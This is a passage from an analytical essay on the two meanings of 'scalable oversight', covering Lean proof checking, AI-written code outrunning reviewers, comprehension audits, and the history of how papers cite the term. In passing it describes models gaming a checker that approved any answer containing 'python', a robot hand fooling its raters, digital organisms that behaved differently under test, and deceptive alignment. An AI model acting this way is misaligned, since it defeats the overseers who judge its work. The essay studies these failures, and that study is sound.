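The formal statement, by contrast, fits in a short, readable file. It defines programs that can add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the product of the two grids exactly, whatever numbers they contain. If the file required the right answer for only one pair of grids, a program could store that answer and do no arithmetic. A tool called Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in the file and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom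 check, someone could add the conclusion as an extra axiom instead of proving it.

Maier had to read the file against the paper to find that the paper's main theorem allows programs to divide but the formal version doesn't. This difference matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite number systems. The paper also gives a minimum for each size of grid, *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which Lean didn't check. For two 10,000-by-10,000 grids, that minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the obvious method.

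Checking with Lean therefore replaces a judgement that few people could make with one that many mathematicians can. It also removes the kind of error that the arithmetic models exploited when their checker approved any answer containing "python". An AI system can't get a false step past Lean, though it could still exploit a badly written statement. Without Lean, readers have to find the mistakes. OpenAI warns that its unformalised results may contain errors, and in October it withdrew three algebraic geometry papers after a sign error was found.

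Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't give people an understanding of it. They have had to work that out afterwards, and for matrix multiplication they made quick progress. OpenAI released the method that achieves exponent 9/4 at the start of October, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), a human-written account, appeared before the end of the month. Other mathematicians proved the same bound independently or extended it. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), the November paper also contained an important result about a different problem, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

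Some institutions have started to test for understanding separately. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of an author explaining the work.

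### More code than anyone can read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task after a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. People can approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, says he barely looks at raw code any more.

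Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes figures on how well its staff understand this code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Programmers propose changes to a repository in pull requests, which others can review and comment on before anyone merges them. The study compared early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the last quarter studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor submitted 17,700 lines of code, up from 6,300 in early 2024.

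The table shows how many merged pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author, and how many comments reviewers left on them. High-volume accounts are ones that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation.

| Pull requests | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
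| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 48% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Excluding the high-volume accounts, these rates work out to about 20,000 comments in March 2024 and 37,000 in June 2026. Reviewers therefore wrote nearly twice as many comments, but on more than four times as much code. The study also covered more repositories in 2026, but comment rates fell by about as much in the 332 that were active throughout.

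These figures are consistent with a shortage of time, but comments are an indirect measure of attention. Clean code needs fewer comments, AI reviewers may now make some of the comments people used to make, and the line counts include program-generated files. The 8-point gap in review rates between pull requests with and without AI also disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention.

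### Auditing the people instead of the code

Since nobody can read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution may consist of many pull requests. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody can cram. For up to about ninety minutes, team members explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

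For every important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer. They need a thorough understanding of the design and the code, but don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

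In one fictional example from the proposal, a program tests many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best. The team lead describes the design well and says that the program excludes any test run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could come out ahead of one that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails, even though a person had reviewed every pull request.

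Auditors check a sample of the work, much as the reviewers with 500 hours did. If a team would fail on 25% of its contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If it would fail on 5%, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. A three-month pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours each. Auditors can therefore detect that a team has generally lost track of its work, but they would easily miss the one contribution in a thousand that nobody understood.

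A pass also doesn't mean the work is sound. In another fictional example, an engineer repeats a test after getting an odd result and reports only the second run. She can't justify leaving out the first, but she understands what she did and why it was a shortcut, so the team passes with advice to be more rigorous. Lean, by contrast, accepts a correct proof even if no one understands it.

No leading AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. If one did, a team might fail because it hadn't had time to read the code or because the code was too hard for it to understand. Pausing the release would give the team time to read, but it wouldn't help if the code was too hard.

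### Does volume come first?

Bodkin and colleagues, who cite both the 2016 and the 2022 definitions of scalable oversight, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before difficulty does. Their data suggests that reviewers are stretched, but it doesn't test the part about difficulty, because it doesn't measure whether reviewers understood what they read.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, comes closest to a rival view. On this account, an agent can outrun its reviewers through speed or through depth, and the fast but ordinary agent is only a transitional case on the way to agents that do both. The paper, which also presents its author's own tool for managing coding agents, models what gets past review when agents rely on project knowledge that is out of date, such as a decision that the team has since reversed. The number of such changes that escape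 is

*E* = *r*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*](1 − ρ*d*),

where *r* is the number of changes the agents make, *k* is how many pieces of knowledge each change relies on, and *s* is the chance that any one piece is out of date. Reviewers read a share ρ of the changes and catch the problem with probability *d* when they read one.

With Gholinejad's illustrative values of *s* = 5%, *k* = 5 and *d* = 80%, about 23% of changes rely on something out of date. Suppose the reviewers can read 100 changes a week. If the agents make 100 a week, about 5 of the out-of-date changes go undetected. If the agents make 400, 72 do. Catching every problem in the 100 changes they read would reduce that only to 68, while adding enough reviewers to read all 400 would reduce it to 18. If the reviewers couldn't recognise the problem, about 90 would go undetected no matter how many changes they read.

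In this model, poor judgement can at most let through every bad change the agents make, while faster agents keep increasing the number of bad changes. This gives some support to the worry about volume. But the values are invented, and *d* stays fixed as agents improve, so the model can't show when depth becomes the bigger problem.

Mathematics is a stronger counterexample. Moshkovitz had trouble with a single paper in her own specialty, and a smaller release would not have made it easier to read. Still, mathematicians had explained and re-proved the 9/4 method within weeks, so some of what seems incomprehensible on the first day may only take time to understand. Volume isn't the only difficulty with ordinary software either, since some participants in the study with planted defects saw the evidence and misread it.

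The claim is therefore most plausible for routine code that experienced engineers know how to check, where the per-action budget Shlegeris describes is probably the limit on oversight. The claim is much weaker as a general forecast, because AI had already produced proofs that specialists couldn't follow at first.

### Choosing between two research plans

A mathematician can check a proof in Lean, and an engineer can at least run the code, but someone choosing between two research plans can do neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Four researchers, from a group of ten with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then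 discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance.

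Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 also did better when it thought for longer, and scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

More time might have helped the researchers too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work. Careful reading could fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

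Discussing the proposals took an extra hour for every 15 and didn't increase the researchers' overall agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement rose only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, so the discussions mainly helped to identify the clear cases.

All these scores measure agreement with a researcher, who may be wrong about which proposal would lead to better research. Finding out would require carrying out both. Baig and colleagues started from human-written proposals for four-month projects by one or two people, so testing one pair of that size could take up to 16 person-months. Even then, the results might not show which project did more to reduce the risks from future systems.

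### Cost and judgement as separate questions

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes scalable oversight as assessing AI on tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation. The table separates expertise from cost and time. Its rows show whether the overseer could judge the work without help, and its columns show whether a reliable check with the best available tools takes a little or a lot of time and money. The same kind of work can belong in different cells. Unread code moves to the bottom row if it contains a type of security hole the reviewers don't know about, and a proof without a Lean version moves to the right-hand column because experts have to read it.

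| | Checking is cheap | Checking is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **The unaided overseer can judge** | The simulated backflip of 2017: a person picks the better of two short clips in a few seconds. | Routine AI-written code: engineers could follow it, but there is too much to read. |
| **The unaided overseer cannot judge** | The Unique Games proof: Lean checks every step, and a person checks that the formal statement says what it should. | Two AI safety research proposals: experts often disagree, and carrying out both projects would take months. |

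## How the change of meaning has confused discussion

A term can change its meaning without much harm if people notice. If they don't, they may credit a paper with a problem it never posed, argue about different things under one name, or neglect one problem because work on the other seems to cover it. For scalable oversight, misplaced credit is easy to document, but clear cases of misdirected work are harder to find.

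### What later papers credit to 2016

In the 2016 list of problems, scalable oversight is about how much time and money evaluation takes. Amodei and colleagues argue in their introduction that researchers can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligent agents, and that such extreme scenarios can make the discussion needlessly speculative.

The introduction to Anthropic's 2022 paper describes scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models in a way that keeps working once they reach broadly human-level performance, and it cites only the 2016 paper for this description. But the 2016 paper's example is a cleaning robot whose user can't spare a few hours to inspect an office. The citation may credit only the term, as citations attached to definitions often do. The change didn't come from outsiders misreading the 2016 paper, though, because two of its six authors,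 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the same attribution. Its review of earlier work cites only the 2016 paper for the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) poses nearly the same question but credits it to the 2022 paper, which does contain it. The table compares seven works.

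| Work | Problem it describes | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Supervising models past human level | 2016 paper |
| *AI Alignment*, 2023 | Evaluation that costs too much, and evaluation that is too hard | 2016 paper, for the term |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | A weaker system supervising a stronger one | None |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Using AI to assist human evaluation | 2016 paper |
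| Overman and Bayati, May 2026 | Supervising systems that may exceed the evaluator | 2016 paper, and in one place also the 2022 paper |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, September 2026 | A weaker overseer supervising a stronger system | 2022 paper |
| Bodkin and colleagues, October 2026 | Both problems, defined separately | 2016 and 2022 papers |

These seven hand-picked works show that the misattribution has lasted and takes more than one form, but they can't show how common it is. Jain and colleagues cite the 2016 section on scalable oversight for the idea of using AI to help a person judge, but the section doesn't propose this. The idea does appear in Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which the 2016 paper mentions in a footnote.

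Bodkin and colleagues give both definitions accurately, describing the 2016 problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Earlier in the same paper, however, they cite the 2016 list and the 2018 paper on amplification together for a problem in which AI produces output "beyond human comprehension". That description fits the 2018 paper, which is about tasks beyond human scale, but not the 2016 list. They then argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people first. This makes volume look like something the early researchers had missed, although the 2016 section was about limited human attention.

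The survey *AI Alignment* lists cost and difficulty as two practical challenges behind the term, but the goal it then states mentions only difficulty: keeping AI systems aligned even when they surpass human expertise. Its diagram of the field has five branches: reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent works with a person towards goals only the person knows. The first branch includes ways to save human labour. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the main framework of the 2016 paper, isn't one of the branches.

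Newcomers are likely to learn only the later meaning. The reference entry *What is scalable oversight?* starts from the claim that people won't be able to reliably judge AI systems much smarter than themselves. A course introduction, *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks*, describes techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reviews the field as a set of protocols such as debate, market-making and self-critique. Someone who starts with these sources has little reason to expect the 2016 paper to be about how often a person has time to check an AI system's behavior.

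### Does the robot hand count?

A 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object became a standard example of an AI system fooling its overseers. People disagree about what kind of failure it was. The forum post *Deceptive failures short of full catastrophe* calls it "camouflage". Training meant to stop a behaviour can easily teach the system only to avoid being seen doing it. The system doesn't have to plan deception or know that it is in training, because the training directly rewards behaviour that gives people the wrong impression.

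Another example in the post is an experiment in which Charles Ofria bred digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To eliminate every mutation that made them copy themselves faster, he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and they evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

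Neither sense of scalable oversight describes this failure well. The test could be run on every mutant, and it correctly measured what each one did during the test. It failed because the organisms behaved differently outside it. More tests of the same kind would have helped against the organisms that sped up at random, but not against those that recognised the test.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan asked how camouflage differs from a failure of scalable oversight. The post's author replied that the two overlap heavily, but that the robot hand was a failure of oversight rather than scalable oversight, since the problem wasn't in scaling oversight to superhuman systems. Oversight can also fail without camouflage, as when developers check only a system's immediate effects and its long-term effects turn out to be terrible. Filan would have called the hand a failure of scalable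 oversight, but accepted that "camouflage" was the better term for it. He later pointed out that Anthropic's description of the problem includes cases where people lack the information to give good feedback. The author still slightly preferred the narrower usage but doubted that it was worth trying to make others change.

Whether the robot hand is an example of a scalable oversight problem depends on the definition. If the term concerns systems people can't judge, the hand doesn't qualify, because anyone could have spotted the trick from the side. It does qualify under the 2016 definition, since a short clip from one angle was used in place of a proper look because it took less effort. However, Filan and the author agreed about what the robot had done, and neither drew a wrong conclusion about how to prevent it.

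A similar disagreement concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is hiding a different goal. One researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, complained that many people divide alignment into "scalable oversight" and "solving deceptive alignment" as if they were unrelated. These people put interpretability in the second group and were surprised to hear that it could help with the first. The post *AI x-risk approximately ordered by embarassment* has a category called "Scalable oversight failure without deceptive alignment", though the name allows for failures that involve both.

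The researcher wanted to use signals from inside a model partly to decide which episodes people should examine closely. If a model seems to be paying suspicious attention to a camera, people can check whether it has tampered with that camera. This would make a limited number of inspections more useful, much as active learning was supposed to in 2016. The work was therefore a more obvious example of scalable oversight by the original definition than by the current one. The misunderstanding took some explaining, and the researcher admitted to having used the term loosely and edited the post that had started the discussion.

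### Whether RLHF was progress

People have described RLHF both as an early success of scalable oversight and as a method whose limits scalable oversight is meant to overcome. Leike took the second view in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published in February 2023. He described AI systems taking on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. RLHF would start to fail once the systems' tasks passed that limit. Scalable oversight was his term for using AI to help people evaluate tasks beyond it. For instance, one language model could point out possible bugs in a code base written by another.

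The following month, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* took the first view. It describes the task as starting with a little good human supervision and getting AI systems to supply much more. It says this idea is "already showing promise" through RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles.

Each view is right about a different problem. The reward model in the backflip experiment generalized from a few human choices to much more behavior than people had judged. It couldn't make those choices more accurate, so the same method would fail where Leike expected it to.

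Anthropic's document explicitly includes both problems. It gives three possible reasons why people may not provide the feedback that training needs:

- They may not be accurate or well-informed enough.
- The AI system may fool them, for example into rewarding misleading advice.
- The issue may be a combination, in which people could give correct feedback with enough effort but can't do so at scale.

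The third reason is close to the 2016 problem. Four months earlier, the same company had defined scalable oversight only in terms of systems that may outperform people. The broader definition arguably describes what a developer faces more usefully, but it means that a claim of progress on scalable oversight could refer to any of the three.

The confusion matters more for readers outside the field. In December 2023 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) repeated that RLHF and Constitutional AI were showing promise, but reduced the three reasons to a remark that people may be unable to provide good feedback "for a number of reasons". A senator couldn't tell from this whether the methods saved human effort or enabled people to supervise systems they couldn't judge. Kaplan added that much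 more work was needed before the methods would be reliable with human-level systems.

A sentence in the paper by Bodkin and colleagues could mislead in the other direction. Just after giving both definitions, they write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production. They seem to mean protocols such as debate. Under the 2016 definition, though, the sentence would be wrong, because developers have used reward models to get more use out of human labels since InstructGPT.

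Because "scalable oversight" has two meanings, it is easy to overstate or understate what RLHF achieved. No clear example has turned up of anyone claiming that RLHF solved scalable oversight, or of a critic denying that RLHF saves labels on the grounds that it fails on tasks people can't judge. Leike expected RLHF to help a lot wherever people can evaluate the work.

### Sample efficiency as a rival topic

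David Krueger had studied agents that must give something up to see their rewards, a problem from the 2016 list. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he described what seemed to be the default view among alignment researchers. They regarded scalable oversight as the only useful research left on outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right objective. They saw no need to worry about sample efficiency when learning from human preferences, because at the extreme developers could pay everyone to give feedback, and in practice a few thousand examples seemed to be enough.

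Krueger disagreed with both parts. He thought developers should make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge without help from AI, or with only conventional tools, rather than aim to build systems such as an "AI CEO", whose decisions nobody could evaluate. He expected even this to require better sample efficiency, because all the human labour available wouldn't be enough to make the systems robustly safe. He also worried that using one AI system to show that another was safe would be circular unless someone had first built a safe assistant. He did see one use for AI-assisted judgement, as a second filter, with developers releasing a system only if people with AI help and people without it both concluded that it was safe.

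One commenter defended work on tasks people can't judge, arguing that the danger comes from building ever more capable models, whether or not anyone employs them as CEOs. If developers kept making models smarter but trained them only on tasks with an outside signal of success, the models would get better at predicting and manipulating whatever people observe. The commenter said that people who want to avoid this should try to stop developers from building such models. Asking researchers not to align models on complex tasks would be counterproductive, the commenter argued, because people may need trustworthy AI help with those tasks if dangerous models appear. Krueger answered that asking developers not to build the models doesn't conflict with asking researchers not to align them on complex tasks, since both requests depend on people being worried enough about AI and able to coordinate.

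Other replies were about who should do the research. One argued that companies will look for superhuman training methods anyway because such methods are profitable, so safety researchers should work on something else. Another pointed out that better sample efficiency also makes AI systems more capable, so Krueger's objection to scalable oversight also applied to his preferred topic. Krueger largely agreed, but said the norm should be to do less ambitious things properly.

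The meaning of scalable oversight had changed so much that Krueger had to argue for sample efficiency as an alternative to it, although by the 2016 definition he was asking for more research on it. But no one in the discussion seems to have been confused. They all used the term in its newer sense and disagreed about what to build and which research would make the world safer.

His description of the default view is one researcher's impression, not a survey. Researchers could also have had a good reason to give sample efficiency a lower priority. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that many tasks aren't too hard now, so developers can pay people for the answers, but that this will eventually stop being true. Someone who accepts this may, without misunderstanding anything, put sample efficiency second because money can make up for a lack of it.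 Krueger's claim that the world's entire workforce would be too small directly challenges that reasoning, and none of the replies addressed it.

Research on scarce labels has continued. Mallen and Belrose explicitly used the 2016 definition in 2024, and others have since studied which comparisons to label and how to divide a labeling budget between people and AI. Much of this work uses other names, such as preference learning or annotation budgets, so searching for "scalable oversight" is now a poor way to find it.

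### When progress on one problem looks like progress on the other

The 2022 experiment is the clearest case of using a result about one problem as evidence about the other. Its five-minute story task mainly showed that an assistant can save time. The abstract combines this result with the one from the exam questions and calls them "an encouraging sign" that researchers can study scalable oversight with present models. That claim is modest, and the abstract mentions the time limit, but a reader who knows only the paper's definition might take both results as evidence about overseers who lack skill.

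Readers could make a similar mistake with a passage in *AI Alignment*. In a section whose stated goal is to oversee systems beyond human expertise, the survey describes a comparison of summarisation models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback. People judged the two models' summaries to be about equally good. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on a task people can judge, which saves money. It can't show that AI labels are right where people can't judge, because the comparison relied on people's judgments. The survey presents AI feedback mainly as a way to reduce the cost of training, but also says that AI supervision with clear guidelines may significantly help to achieve scalable oversight.

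The opposite can happen too, when a method for overseeing stronger systems relies on a plentiful supply of correct evaluations. Overman and Bayati have several weak overseers, such as small models or simple safety checks, score the actions that a stronger agent is considering. They compare these scores with the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. If *U* is how much the agent likes an action and Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

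*U* − λΔ.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. At λ = 0 it ignores the overseers, and at a high enough λ it always picks the default. After each action, the method updates λ according to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 5% and η is 0.1. A harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one. This is how the method keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below one action in 20, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to be as difficult as possible. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

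The overseers don't need to understand the agent or agree about what it should do, so the method does address oversight by weaker judges. But the formula requires a value of ℓₜ after every action. If finding out whether an action did harm takes two hours, the company with 10,000 actions would need 20,000 hours of review. If its reviewers can't recognise the harm, they will report ℓₜ = 0 every time. λ would then fall from its starting value of 1 to zero after 200 actions, and the system would stop responding to its overseers.

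This doesn't undermine the guarantee, which covers only harm that somebody observes. Many software failures are quick and easy to detect, so the assumption will often be reasonable. But the paper that Overman and Bayati cite for the term "scalable oversight" is about the time and effort it takes to find out whether an action was good.

### Google DeepMind's "amplified oversight"

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid the ambiguity by using a different term. In July 2024, one of its researchers still used the old term in *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk about giving human raters AI assistance. By December, she and her colleagues were writing about "amplified oversight", the term in the title of a post by Jain and colleagues. They explain in a later paper that "scalable oversight" can also mean overseeing a large number of inputs.

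The new name is clearer because "amplified" describes how the method strengthens a person's judgement with AI. "Scalable" doesn't specify what is growing, which could be the number of actions, their difficulty or the gap in ability between the system and its overseer. "Amplified" also fits debate and AI-written criticism better than it fits a reward model that copies human choices.

The new name doesn't completely separate the two problems, however. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, people checked only the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. This improved accuracy and saved people from checking the rest. A method that chooses what people check therefore deals with large numbers of inputs as well as hard ones. Papers published in 2026, including those by Overman and Bayati and by Bodkin and colleagues, also still use the old name, "scalable oversight".

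### The case that little harm was done

Someone could reasonably reply that there is only one problem, and that researchers focused on different parts of it as AI improved. The 2016 paper offers some support for this. Its section on safe exploration considers having a person approve an agent's risky actions, and says this runs into the scalable oversight problem because the agent may need to take too many actions, or take them "too fast for humans to judge them". An engineer might easily judge a power-grid controller's decision from a recording, but not in the fraction of a second before it takes effect, and whether she lacks time or ability is mostly a matter of wording. The paper also warns that systems with direct control over the world may cause harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee.

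On this view, correct verdicts differ only in how much money or time they take. A choice between two clips of a robot cost less than a cent, a full review of a software change might take two hours, and comparing two research plans might take months. At the extreme, no budget would be enough to get a correct verdict. Shlegeris similarly conceded that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. The remedies also overlap, since an assistant that points to a bug saves an expert time and may let a beginner find a bug she would otherwise have missed.

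This is a good argument about correct verdicts, but overseers don't always know whether their verdicts are correct. An office manager who can't spare three hours knows that she hasn't inspected the office, but a reviewer who has never heard of a security hole completes the review with the usual effort and approves the code, with no sign that anything is missing. If overseers always said "I can't tell" when a task was beyond them, the two problems would be the same, because a difficult case would just be a missing label. The 2017 experiment allowed that answer and discarded those pairs, but the people who watched the robot hand thought they could judge what they saw.

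A more practical defence is that researchers usually make clear which meaning they intend. The 2022 paper defines its term in the first sentence of its abstract, and most of the later papers also explain which problem they are working on. Filan and the post's author found the source of their disagreement within a few comments. A misplaced citation doesn't affect an experiment, and the validity of Overman and Bayati's guarantee doesn't depend on their citations.

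On the whole, this defence is right. The documented harm is mostly small: some wrong citations, a few explanations in comment threads and a vague sentence in a statement to the Senate. The best evidence of greater harm comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who write that they know of no work on how human overseers could keep up with AI output in bulk, including the code and experiments that AI produces when it automates AI research. They may be right if they mean only methods for teams that review such code. But the 2016 section was about stretching limited human oversight, and Shlegeris had argued in 2024 that overseeing large numbers of actions was the central case of scalable oversight. Some of that older work is directly relevant to their proposal, in which auditors have to choose which of a company's many contributions to examine. Researchers were already studying how to make such choices,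 under the name "active learning", before the term "scalable oversight" existed.
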